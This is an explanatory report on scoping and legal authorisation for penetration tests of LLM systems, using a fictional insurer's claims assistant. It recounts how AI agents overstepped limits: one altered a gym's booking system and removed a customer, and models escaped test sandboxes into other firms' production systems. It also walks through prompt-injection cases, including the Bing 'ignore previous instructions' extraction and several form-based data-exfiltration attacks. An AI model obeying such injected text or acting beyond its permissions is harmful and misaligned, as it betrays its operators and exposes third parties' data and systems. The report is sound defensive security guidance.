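# Penetration testing of systems that use language models: scope, rules of engagement and provider permission for prompt-injection tests

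## What is a penetration test, and what changes when the system contains a language model?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, carried out with the owner's permission. The client, the organisation that runs the system, hires or appoints a tester, who uses the tools and methods of real attackers and reports how far the attack got. Clients commission these tests to learn which weaknesses an intruder could use, how skilled the intruder would have to be, and whether their staff would notice.

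*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) is the usual reference text. Published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and known to practitioners as SP 800-115, it separates penetration tests from vulnerability scans. A scanner reports that a weakness may exist, while a penetration tester confirms the weakness by exploiting it, and often combines several small weaknesses to gain more access than any one of them would give. The work has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Nobody touches the target during planning. During discovery, testers gather information and look for weak points to attack. The attack often leads back to more discovery because new access exposes new targets. Reporting runs alongside the other phases.

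### Scope, rules of engagement and the authorisation letter

The scope is the written list of systems, data, accounts and techniques that a test covers and excludes. In 2008 it consisted mostly of network addresses. Scarfone and colleagues told planners to identify the permitted systems by IP address and to keep an "exclude list" of systems testers must not touch, such as a payroll database too important to risk. They also wanted forbidden activities written down "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation".

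The rules of engagement set out how the test will run. The template in SP 800-115 has seven parts:

- an introduction, with the purpose, scope, assumptions and risks
- logistics: named people, schedule, test site and equipment
- communication, including what happens after an incident and when testing must halt
- the target systems, with the exclude list
- execution: allowed and forbidden activities, and the handling of test data
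- reporting
- a signature page, for at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management

A client needs this document because its own policies normally forbid anyone to attack its systems. The signed rules lift that ban for the listed activities, and the testers then need no further permission from the client. But a client can lift only its own bans. Scarfone and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a third party hosting part of the client's network usually has to consent in writing too, and that the same applies to machines that several organisations share. They covered this in one paragraph as an awkward case, but it is the normal case for a system built on somebody else's language model.

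The authorisation letter is a memorandum of one or two pages that testers can show to a system owner or user who challenges them. It lists the permitted and forbidden systems and activities, and names a contact in the client's security group who can confirm that the test is genuine.

SP 800-115 came out fourteen years before ChatGPT and is not a standard for AI. Its structure has lasted better than its technical detail. The essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* keeps the template's authorisation, bounded targets, stop conditions and signatures. It adds facts that a tester in 2008 had no reason to record, including the model version, the state of the agent's memory and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's output is.

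### How a penetration test differs from AI red teaming

Vendors sell tests of AI systems as penetration tests and as red-teaming, so a buyer has to know what each term covers. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the AI's developers. That definition fits a model developer examining its own product fairly well, but not an ordinary company testing an application whose model developer may not know about the test.

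The term "AI red teaming" has also narrowed. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces how it came to mean mostly typing prompts into chatbots, which some experts consider closer to stress-testing software than to red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in the research literature when it compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper involved an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, when scope and rules are settled. The cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement much better, but none of their teams exploited an AI component.

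Sinha and colleagues want the two practices to merge, arguing that attackers go for the weakest link, whether that is a model or a badly configured server. This is their answer to the view that AI differs in kind from other software and that security procedure would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For a client with a deployed system, their answer seems right, since an attack on any part of the system can cause losses. But the opposing view has a point about what counts as success.

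A conventional tester can show a stolen file or an administrator's login as evidence. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an attack that produces neither. An AI assistant sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst. The system has failed at its purpose, although nobody has broken into a server or taken a password. The paper therefore extends "penetration" to cover behaviour that an attacker can feasibly induce and that defeats an operational objective of the system. A strange or offensive output is not a finding in itself; the tester has to show a realistic path for an attacker and a named objective that failed. The client must therefore write down, before the test, which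 outcomes would count as a failure.

### The running example: an insurer's claims assistant

This report uses a fictional insurer as its example from here on. Anyone, including policyholders and garages, can email its claims address. An AI assistant reads the incoming email, searches the insurer's policy documents, opens and updates tickets in a service that another company runs, and can propose payments of up to 500 euros. Proposals go into a queue in the insurer's own payment system, where a claims handler approves or rejects them.

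At the centre is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself it only produces text. The insurer's developers have surrounded it with other parts:

- The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the application places before everything else the model reads. Here it tells the model to handle motor and household claims and to stay polite.
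- The **retrieval store** is a searchable collection of documents. Software picks the passages that seem relevant to a claim and adds them to the model's input.
- **Memory** consists of notes that the application saves from earlier work and supplies again later, for instance that a claimant prefers the telephone.
- A **tool** is a function that the application runs when the model's output asks for it. The assistant has tools to search the store, write a ticket and propose a payment.
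- A **Model Context Protocol (MCP) server** is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through a common interface, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The ticketing company runs one, and the assistant reaches the tickets through it.

An agent is a language model that can call tools to act on other systems, often over many steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes much the same components. It warns that every component widens the attack surface and that a tool can send instructions back to the model.

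A claim arrives by email. The application combines the email with the system prompt, any memory and some passages of policy wording, then sends the text through the insurer's AI gateway, a proxy that authenticates, filters and logs calls to AI services. The gateway passes the text to the model host, the cloud platform that runs the model. The model's reply comes back the same way, and if it contains a tool request, the application carries it out. Many organisations and people have a stake in this process.

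| Party | Place in the example |
|---|---|
| Client | The insurer. It runs the application, retrieval store, memory, payment system and AI gateway. |
| Tester | An outside security firm that the insurer hires. |
| Model provider | The company that developed the model and sets its usage policy. |
| Model host | The cloud platform through which the insurer reaches the model. |
| Ticketing company | A connected service. It runs the ticketing service and its MCP server, for the insurer and for many other customers. |
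| Email company | A connected service. It hosts the claims mailbox. |
| Correspondents | Policyholders, garages and others whose messages and personal data pass through the system. |

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document above. The chatbot revealed its hidden instructions.

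In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later, without needing to talk to the model. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. Anyone who knows the claims assistant's email address could attack it in the same way.

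A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce output that its provider's safeguards should prevent. For example, if a provider has trained its model not to insult people, a user might get a page of insults by asking for the lines of a foul-mouthed pirate in a play. That user has evaded the provider's rule about what the model may say. The job applicant instead broke the recruiter's rule about whose instructions the model should follow, and the output was ordinary, since recruiting software approves CVs every day. Attackers can combine jailbreaks with prompt injection, but many injection tests need no jailbreak, which is worth making clear when a client asks a provider for permission.

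Developers have no complete fix for prompt injection because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and a careless application runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the system prompt, email and policy wording as one run of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them together.

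Developers can mark untrusted passages as data, filter out suspicious messages, or train a model to give priority to the system prompt. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little less pessimistic, pointing to research systems that try to restore the separation, but they conclude that in current products it is fragile and hard to validate across many steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe input controls as a partial mitigation.

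AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a page for customers of the model-hosting service Amazon Bedrock, still likens prompt injection to SQL injection. Its recommendations include removing special characters from input and using parameterised queries. These measures help protect the database behind an application, but they do little against an injection in plain English, which contains no special characters to remove.

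If some injections will always get through, showing that one does tells the client little. It is more useful to find out what the attacker could do next. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them on their behalf, and the damage can be as bad as if the attacker had direct access to the tools. He passes on the design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The claims assistant breaks this rule because it reads mail from strangers and, in the same session, can propose payments that no stranger could propose. An attack is also harder to detect, because the logs would show the insurer's own assistant using a tool it is authorized to use.

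### Four assumptions that no longer hold

Ordinary scoping assumes that the client owns the target, the target has a fixed boundary, the same input gives the same result, and a proof of concept has no side effects. Security testers knew of exceptions to these assumptions long before language models, and Scarfone and colleagues made provision for some of them, but all four assumptions fail at once for the claims assistant.

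**The client owns only part of the target.** The insurer owns its system prompt, documents, gateway and payment queue. The model belongs to the provider and runs on the host's machines, and the tickets are held by a company that serves other customers from the same platform. The insurer is still responsible for testing parts of the system it does not own. AWS secures the infrastructure beneath Bedrock but makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection, and tells the customer to test for it using methods that include penetration testing. The insurer therefore has to test a system built around a model it does not own, and its signed authorization does not determine whether the provider's terms allow a particular attack.

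When a system includes an agent, the scope of the test has to cover tools, accounts and data paths as well as machines. A list of IP addresses works when the tester chooses each machine to attack, but an agent chooses its own next step, partly based on what it has just read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that agents may start sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation that operators cannot always see. They add that some tools load new software packages as they run, and that tools may act outside the area the system monitors. In the insurer's case, even a new ticket may trigger an automatic message to a garage, or another customer-service agent may read the ticket and act on it.

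**The same input can give different results.** A good finding in a conventional penetration test lists steps that anyone can repeat, but identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions. A malicious email that the assistant ignores on Monday may work on Tuesday. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors attribute this variation to chance in the model's output, differences in the surrounding text, and changes in the environment. They add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, which makes test results harder to rely on. Because results vary, Allahbakhsh and colleagues ask for success rates over repeated runs and a record of the conditions. The rules of engagement therefore need to state the number of attempts in advance. Results also go out of date when the provider changes the model or the client adds a tool.

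**A proof of concept can have side effects.** Security testers customarily demonstrate a weakness with some harmless act and then stop. Microsoft's rules for testing its online services forbid any action that exploits a vulnerability beyond the initial proof of concept. This custom never guaranteed safety. Scarfone and colleagues warned that penetration testing can damage systems or put them out of operation, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. With an agent, the risk arises earlier because the proof itself is usually an action. To show that an email can control the claims assistant, the tester has to make the assistant do something, such as write a ticket on another company's platform or put a payment in front of a claims handler who does not know about the test.

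The agent may also do more than anyone asked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an August 2026 incident in which an AI assistant, asked by its own user to book classes at an Australian gym, altered the gym's booking system to reserve them earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. A tester who sends the claims assistant a hostile email has even less control over what it does, and an instruction to stop after the first success may come too late to prevent the ticket, the message to the garage and the payment proposal.

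## Which parts of the system have to be listed in the scope?

For the claims assistant, a scope drawn from the insurer's network records would list a few servers but omit the email address through which any stranger can send the model text. *LLMs in Applications*, a guide from the software-testing firm Include Security, starts instead with what the model can access. Because people can often manipulate a model into doing what they want, the firm assumes that anyone who can reach the model can also read whatever the model can read and do whatever it can do.

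Its example is an imaginary support chatbot that can reset the security token on a customer's account. The system prompt allows customers to reset only their own tokens. The chatbot refuses when Eve, a customer, asks it to reset Bob's token, but does so when she writes that Bob has requested the reset. The fault is in the account system, which carries out any reset the chatbot requests without checking who asked for it. A scope limited to the chat window would leave out the component that needs repair.

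Include Security had in mind a chatbot with a logged-in user. The claims assistant has no such user, so "anyone who can reach the model" has to mean everyone whose words end up in its input.

### Tracing text from each source to each action

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) begins its planning steps with system and network diagrams. The planner works out how the model's inputs and outputs connect to other components, and whether an attacker who controlled the output could go on to attack the whole system. If an application uses one model to write search queries, another to write answers and a third to inspect them, the planner lists each model separately.

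For the claims assistant, the work could go like this:

1. List everyone who can put text where the model will read it, including people without an account.
2. Follow that text through every place that stores, copies or summarises it on the way to the model.
3. List everything that can happen because of the model's output: tool calls, but also screens that display the output and software that reacts to it automatically.
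4. For each pair of source and action, note what stands between them, whether a filter, a permission check, a person or nothing.
5. Name the owner of every component along the way.

One path runs from a garage's email through the mailbox, the application, the gateway, the model and the ticket tool to a ticket on another company's platform. An automatic message then goes back to the garage. On a slower path, the assistant saves a note from a claimant's email to memory, and the application feeds it to the model a month later, when the same person reports a different accident.

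Diagrams show what the developers intended, so the insurer should check them against the running system. It can send a test email containing a canary, which is a harmless, unique marker, and then search the mailbox, memory, tickets and logs for it. Every place the canary appears belongs in the inventory, even if the diagram omits it.

Even a small system with four sources of text and five possible actions has twenty paths, and few budgets cover them all equally. One way to rank them comes from Naor Paz, the head of Capsule Security, which sells protection for agents. In the VentureBeat report *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Paz names three conditions that together make an agent exploitable: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Paths that meet all three are a sensible place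 to start if the client mainly fears data theft. The insurer also has to worry about fraud, and a false payment proposal needs only untrusted text and a tool that moves money.

### Channels that bring in untrusted text

The scope needs a separate entry for each channel that carries messages to the model, and each entry should name the channel's owner. An insurer, for example, may control its claims address while an email company runs the mailbox. Testers send messages through each channel and record a finding when a message causes something its sender isn't authorized to cause. Clients tend to list the channels they built for talking to the AI and forget older ones built for other purposes.

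On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two flaws that attackers could exploit through ordinary forms. The first, ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. An attacker could type instructions disguised as a system message into a comment field on a public form. Copilot Studio added the comment to the agent's own instructions without sanitizing it. In Capsule's test, the agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook. The data-loss filter was not triggered because the agent was allowed to send email through Outlook.

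The other flaw, PipeLeak, affected Agentforce, an agent platform from the customer-database company Salesforce. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attacker hid instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to review the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions, fetched customer records and emailed them out. Capsule found no cap on the number of records, and the employee saw no sign that they had been sent.

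Capsule timed the disclosure to coincide with its launch and a funding round, so it had a reason to make the flaws sound serious. But Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak and patched it in January 2026. Salesforce acknowledged the injection in PipeLeak and disputed only the way data could get out, which it called "configuration-specific" because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions.

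Within about a year, three research teams attacked the same type of Salesforce form, and each sent data out by a different route. The Hacker News (2025) reported the first attack, ForcedLeak, in which researchers at Noma put instructions in the form's description field. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses to which an agent could send data. PipeLeak got around that restriction by using email. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the third attack, SalesBleed, in which researchers at Zenity Labs sent the data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Salesforce fixed that in August 2026. If a client had added each route to its inventory as it was reported but never listed the form, the inventory would not have covered the next attack.

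Vulnerability databases don't help much with this. The public record for ShareLeak, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces, has a one-sentence description: an unauthenticated attacker can view sensitive information over the network. It leaves out that the attack was a prompt injection and that it started in a comment field.

Forms are only one of many ways text can enter the system. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists web chat, Teams channels, email, SharePoint forms and a programming interface among the routes into a Copilot Studio agent. Attackers can still use email. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that the victim never has to click. The insurer should list the mailbox, the attachments, any text that software reads from photographs, and the comments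 that garages can add to tickets.

### Instructions, documents and memory

The **system prompt** normally belongs to the client, although an agent platform may add instructions. Testers try to extract it or override it. A leaked instruction to stay polite is hardly worth reporting, but a prompt that contains a password is a finding, and so is one that, as with Eve and Bob, is the only thing preventing a harmful action. Clients often list the prompt but omit the settings around it. The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants testers to collect the API parameters, any details of extra training, and the results of earlier tests by other organisations.

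The **retrieval store** has one owner, but many parties may be able to add documents to it. Testers plant a document to see whether it changes what the assistant does for somebody else, or they ask questions to see whether the assistant quotes documents that the person asking could not open. Either result is a finding. The software that fills the store is easy to overlook. Devansh asks in *AI pentest scoping playbook*, a practitioner's guide, how documents get into the store and who controls that process. If the insurer imports repair guidelines from garages every night, garages can write to the store. The scope should also name whoever removes the planted document afterwards, including from the index, which may hold its own copy of the text.

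**Memory** rarely appears in an inventory because developers think of it as a feature rather than a database. The client usually owns it, but an agent platform may keep it on the vendor's machines. Testers try to get an instruction saved in one session and acted on in another, and success is a finding even if nothing harmful happens in the first session. Capsule says it found such attacks in coding agents that it declined to name. Nobody else can check that claim, so it is better treated as a reason to test than as evidence of how common the problem is. A test on a live system can also leave instructions behind, so the insurer should list memory together with a way to erase the testers' entries.

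### Tools, the accounts they use, and protocol servers

The scope entry "ticket tool" gives a tester very little information because it omits the service behind the tool and the account the tool uses to log in. The insurer wrote the tool, but another company runs the service, and the account may have far more rights than the tool needs. Testers try to make the agent call the tool with values chosen by the attacker. They have a finding if the call succeeds and the attacker could not have made it directly.

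Scope lists usually omit the account the assistant uses. Include Security would rather keep the model away from security-relevant functions and have it tell users how to make the change themselves. If the model must have access, the firm wants the application to send the user's own credentials with each request, out of the model's reach, so that the system behind the tool can check them. The claims assistant cannot do this because the people who write to it have no credentials. It uses one service account for everybody, and if that account can open every ticket, a stranger might be able to do the same by sending an email. For this reason, the Japan AI Safety Institute tells planners to collect information on each plug-in's privileges. The scope entry should therefore give the account, the records it can reach, the changes it can make, and whether anyone can undo them.

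Tool names are a poor guide to what the tools return or change. In PipeLeak, the agent used a function named "GetLeadsInformation", which sounds like a simple lookup, to pull customer records in bulk. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which a simple prompt injection led an agent to leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Testers should see what each tool returns and changes before anyone settles the scope.

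A **protocol server**, such as the ticketing company's MCP server, sits between the agent and the tools. It sends the agent tool descriptions and results, which the model reads as text. Testers check whether instructions in that text can redirect the agent, and whether the server accepts requests that the insurer's account should not be able to make. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* describes a commercial test that includes checks for security flaws and insecure configuration in MCP. Clients tend to remember the servers that suppliers run but miss the small ones that their own developers have installed. The insurer can include its own account and settings on the ticketing server in the scope, but the ticketing company owns the server and has not yet agreed to any testing.

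### Tools that the agent discovers during the test

An MCP server provides its list of tools when an agent requests it, and the operator can change the list at any time. If the ticketing company adds a text-messaging tool on the third day of the test, the claims assistant may start using it that afternoon, and a list of tools made on the first day will not cover it.

To keep a tool out of scope, the client has to disconnect it or replace it with a harmless imitation. Writing that all unlisted tools are out of scope does not help much, because the scope binds only the testers. An email that the rules allow may still lead the agent to use a tool that nobody has discussed.

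The insurer can combine a dated list with a rule for everything that is not on it. On the first morning it saves a copy of every tool's name, description and permissions. The rule might read:

> Tools that are not on the list dated [date] are out of scope. The client blocks them at the application during the test. If a new tool appears, the testers record it and tell the client's contact, who may add it in writing after confirming its owner, account and effects.

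The same rule can cover sub-agents and software packages that load during a run, but blocking new tools makes the test less like ordinary operation. An insurer that wants to know how its assistant handles unfamiliar tools can set up its own server and add an invented tool halfway through the test. If the assistant uses the tool without anyone's approval, that is itself a finding.

### Does an established provider's API narrow the scope?

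Using a large company's model reduces what a client has to test, but often by less than the client assumes. The audit firm Schellman lists six scoping questions in *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), which the Cloud Security Alliance republished. According to Schellman, established providers take on the security of their API endpoints and external network and, to some extent, data privacy. The client still has to protect its API keys, handle the model's output safely, and keep logs so that misuse does not lead to a large bill.

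The Japan AI Safety Institute says that commercial models generally allow only black-box testing, in which the tester sees inputs and outputs but not the model's internals. Logs may be limited, and the training data is unknown. The institute says testers should avoid sending so many requests that they could affect other customers. It adds that providers have often already defended against known attacks, so testers can concentrate on whether those defences work and on newer methods.

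Using the model through an API takes the training data, the model's weights and the provider's servers off the list, but the insurer's tools, documents and mailboxes all stay on it. Devansh considers it a common mistake to trust the provider's API and forget that the client's own application may be putting personal data into prompts and running the model's output unchecked.

ShareLeak is a harder case for the clients' assumption because the fault was on the vendor's side. Microsoft's platform joined the form text to the agent's instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw internally, and customers had nothing to install. But a customer's tester could have found the flaw from outside by filling in the customer's own form, and the customer had decided which lists the agent could read and whether it could email strangers. A client may therefore need to test a path end to end even when the path includes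 a component the client must not attack directly.

The model endpoint gets an entry that names the provider, the host, the exact model version and the region. Findings there include a key that works from outside the insurer's network, or a way to switch the assistant to a cheaper and less robust model. The gateway needs a separate entry because the insurer owns it and can allow much more testing. Testers look for ways around the gateway, such as an old script that calls the model host directly. HackerOne asks clients for the rate limits at the application, the gateway and the provider. This is worth copying because a rate limit that interrupts a test can look like a successful defence.

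### Filters, screens, logs, people and other agents

**Guardrails** are filters and classifiers that inspect what goes into or comes out of the model. They may belong to the client, the host, the provider or all three. Testers try to get a harmful action past them. In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious but the data still got out, so an inventory has to record whether each guardrail blocks, warns or only logs when it detects something. It should also record whether the guardrails will be on during the test. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a Copilot Studio agent that Microsoft fixed within two months. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised their text. A tester who retries the same text after such a fix will learn only that the filter recognises it. The insurer can see what the remaining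 defences stop by turning the filter off in a separate copy of the system.

**Places that display or execute the output** are often missing from the scope because they look like ordinary software. Include Security warns that if a program passes the model's output to a command line, an attacker may be able to run code on the server. A chat window can also leak data. Varonis, a data-security company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sent its answers to the browser piece by piece, so the browser could request an image before Copilot had finished writing. A guardrail then turned the answer into harmless text, but the browser had already sent the request with data in it. For the insurer, this entry covers the claims handlers' browser, the preview pane in the ticketing service and any email program that shows the assistant's replies.

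**Logs and traces** record the prompts, outputs and tool calls. The client, the gateway's vendor or a monitoring company may hold them. A test adds hostile text to them, and possibly personal data. Testers have a finding if an attack left no usable record, or if staff with no reason to see claims can read them in the log. The item most often left out of the scope is an AI tool that reads the logs. If the insurer uses one to summarise them, the logs are another channel through which untrusted text reaches a model.

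**Human approval** is also an asset, usually owned by the business department that employs the approver. Salesforce offered it as the answer to PipeLeak, but Paz objected that a person who has to approve every operation is just clicking through the agent's actions. Who is right depends on what the approver sees. The insurer's testers should check whether the payment screen shows the original email beside the assistant's summary, or whether an attacker could use the summary to hide what is odd about the claim. A misleading screen is a finding even if nobody has approved anything yet. Testing the handlers themselves is more delicate. Devansh gives social engineering of employees as an example of what to exclude, and sending handlers an unannounced false claim comes close to that.

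**Other agents** may act on what the claims assistant writes, and their owner can be a different department or company. Testers plant a canary in a ticket along with an instruction, and record a finding if a second agent obeys the instruction. HackerOne's test plan includes attempts to make one compromised agent affect others. Clients leave these agents out of the scope because no diagram of the claims assistant would include them, and sometimes because the security team doesn't know they exist. Tenable points out that any employee can build an agent with Copilot Studio's no-code interface. The insurer should therefore ask its departments who reads claims tickets and what software they use to do it.

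### What the published questionnaires miss

Most scoping questions come from people who sell tests, which affects what they ask. HackerOne uses eight items to choose between two products and calculate the hours. They are the number of AI functions, retrieval, agents, user roles, guardrails, the model or provider, rate limits, and whether the system is publicly accessible. The smaller product is for AI features that support an existing application. It covers prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information, but not agents with more power than they need, which the security group OWASP calls "excessive agency" in its list of ten LLM risks. An insurer that described its assistant as a feature of the claims system would therefore buy a test that left out payments and tickets.

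The questionnaires cover entry points poorly. The insurer could truthfully tell HackerOne that the claims assistant is not publicly accessible, because it has no web page. Devansh's list of more than eighty questions includes how users interact with the model, with web apps, APIs, chat and mobile apps as examples, but someone who fills in a sales form is not a user in that sense. The Japan AI Safety Institute comes closer by having planners examine the sources a model refers to, such as internal databases and web pages. None of the three includes a direct question about who outside the organisation can write something that the model will read, and a better form would start with that question.

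The sources differ more on tools. Schellman's questions, from April 2024, do not mention tools, retrieval or agents, although a thoughtful client who followed its advice to ask "What's the worst that could happen" would consider them. HackerOne asks for the number and type of agents but not what they can do. Devansh devotes eighteen questions to plug-ins and agents, including their permissions, their memory and whether they can start other agents. Include Security offers a principle instead of a form, which suits a small application better than one with thirty tools. It also uses the principle to set the price, since a model with more access takes more hours to test.

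Ownership gets the least attention. Devansh wants every component listed with its owner, version and environment, but gives only one line to whether the client has the legal right to test. The Japan AI Safety Institute classifies components as commercial, open-source or in-house, and tells testers to follow the terms of outside services and notify the organisations that a test may affect. But its planning chapter has no entry for persistent memory or human approval.

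The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, takes another approach. According to Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, the first version came out in November 2025 and divides the tests into four layers: application, model, data and infrastructure. A chapter on mapping threats to the system's architecture comes before the tests. The layers are useful for checking that a test plan has no large gap, but less useful for drawing boundaries, since an email that leads to a payment proposal crosses several of them. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

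A client could reasonably use the Japanese guide for the method, Devansh's questions as a checklist, and HackerOne's form only when requesting a quote.

### The inventory for the claims assistant

In the insurer's inventory, entries marked "in" need only the insurer's signature before testing begins. "Conditional" entries also need something else first, such as a supplier's consent or a test account. "Out" entries are off limits, and the insurer disconnects any that the assistant could reach by itself.

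| Asset | Owner | Status | Entry in the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims address, with attachments and text in photographs | Insurer | In | Testers write from listed addresses to a test mailbox. |
| Email company's servers | Email company | Out | No direct attacks. |
| Ticket comments by garages | Ticketing company hosts them | Conditional | Test tickets only, once the ticketing company agrees. |
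| System prompt and model settings | Insurer | In | Testers receive a copy with version numbers. |
| Retrieval store and nightly import | Insurer | In | Testers use a copy of the store. The insurer deletes planted documents. |
| Memory | Insurer | In | Invented claimants only. The insurer erases their notes. |
| Search tool and its account | Insurer | In | Includes attempts to read documents outside the claim. |
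| Ticket tool and its account | Insurer; the ticketing company runs the service | Conditional | Needs a separate test workspace. |
| Payment proposal tool | Insurer | Conditional | Needs a test queue that cannot pay anyone. |
| Ticketing MCP server | Ticketing company | Conditional | Requests through the assistant only, with consent. No direct attacks. |
| Tools that appear after the listed date | Varies | Out | The insurer blocks them until its contact adds them in writing. |
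| AI gateway and API keys | Insurer | In | Includes attempts to bypass the gateway. |
| Model, through the assistant | Model provider and model host | Conditional | Depends on their terms for each type of attack. |
| Model weights, provider's and host's servers | Model provider and model host | Out | No direct attacks and no floods of requests. |
| Insurer's input and output filters | Insurer | In | One round with filters on, one with filters off in a separate copy. |
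| Host's built-in filters | Model host | Conditional | Depends on the host's terms. |
| Claims handlers' screens | Insurer | In | Includes images, links and hidden text. |
| Logs and traces | Insurer | In | Testers check what each attack left behind and who can read it. |
| Claims handlers' decisions | Insurer's claims department | Conditional | Needs the department's approval and a briefed supervisor. |
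| Customer-service agent that reads tickets | Insurer's service department | Conditional | Canary tickets only, with its messages switched off. |
| Automatic messages to garages | Insurer | Out | The insurer disables them in the test workspace. |
| Real policyholders and garages | Themselves | Out | Testers send them nothing and use none of their claims. |

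## Who has the legal power to authorise the test?

The insurer can authorise attacks on whatever it owns or controls. Its signature on the rules of engagement is enough to authorise tests of the system prompt, the retrieval store, the AI gateway and the other items marked "in" on the inventory. But the insurer cannot consent on behalf of the model provider, the model host or the ticketing company, and it cannot waive the rights of the people whose claims the assistant reads.

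Paying for a service does not give a customer the power to authorise an attack on it. The ticketing company lets the insurer open and update tickets, but that does not entitle the insurer to let a security firm attack the ticketing service. Each party whose system or data the attack reaches therefore has to permit what happens there, and one party's permission does not cover another's system or data.

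### One email, followed to the ticket

Suppose a tester emails the claims address a false repair estimate with a hidden instruction to write a canary into a ticket for a different claim.

| Step | Whose system or data | Whose permission the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tester sends the email. | The tester's mail service and the email company that hosts the claims mailbox | The insurer's, for the mailbox. Both mail companies' terms also have to allow the message. |
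| 2. The application adds the system prompt, memory and policy passages. | The insurer, and any real claimants whose details are in memory | The insurer's. For real data, it also needs a legal basis for using them in a test. |
| 3. The gateway checks the text and forwards it. | The insurer | The insurer's, and the vendor's if a vendor runs the gateway. |
| 4. The host receives the text and the model processes it. | The model host and the model provider | Both companies', through their terms or a written exception. |
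| 5. The application carries out the model's tool request. | The insurer | The insurer's. |
| 6. The MCP server accepts the request and changes the ticket. | The ticketing company | The ticketing company's. |
| 7. The change sends a message to a garage, or another agent acts on it. | The garage, or whoever runs the other agent | Theirs. Without it, the insurer switches this step off. |

The insurer can avoid the sixth step by connecting the assistant to an imitation of the ticketing service, but it still needs the fourth because even a test otherwise confined to its own systems sends hostile text through the provider's model. Replacing that model with one the insurer runs itself would solve the legal problem, but the insurer would then be testing a different system.

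Companies with far more experience of AI have run tests that reached other organisations' systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes two disclosures from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a testing sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic's models gained access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Both developers were entitled to test their own models, but that gave them no right to enter anyone else's systems. The claims assistant would not need to break out of a sandbox to reach another company's server, because it writes to one as part of its normal work.

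### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. It can matter to a European insurer because the provider, the host or the ticketing company may be American. Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and to obtain information from a protected computer by doing so. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer.

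Companies can also sue under the CFAA if a violation costs them at least $5,000 within a year. That amount is easy to reach when employees' time counts as a cost. In a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the trial court counted the hours that Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Perplexity's agent.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer, had used his valid access to a police database to get information for a buyer. The Court held that he did not "exceed authorized access", even though his purpose was forbidden. A person who is allowed to use a computer exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are closed to them.

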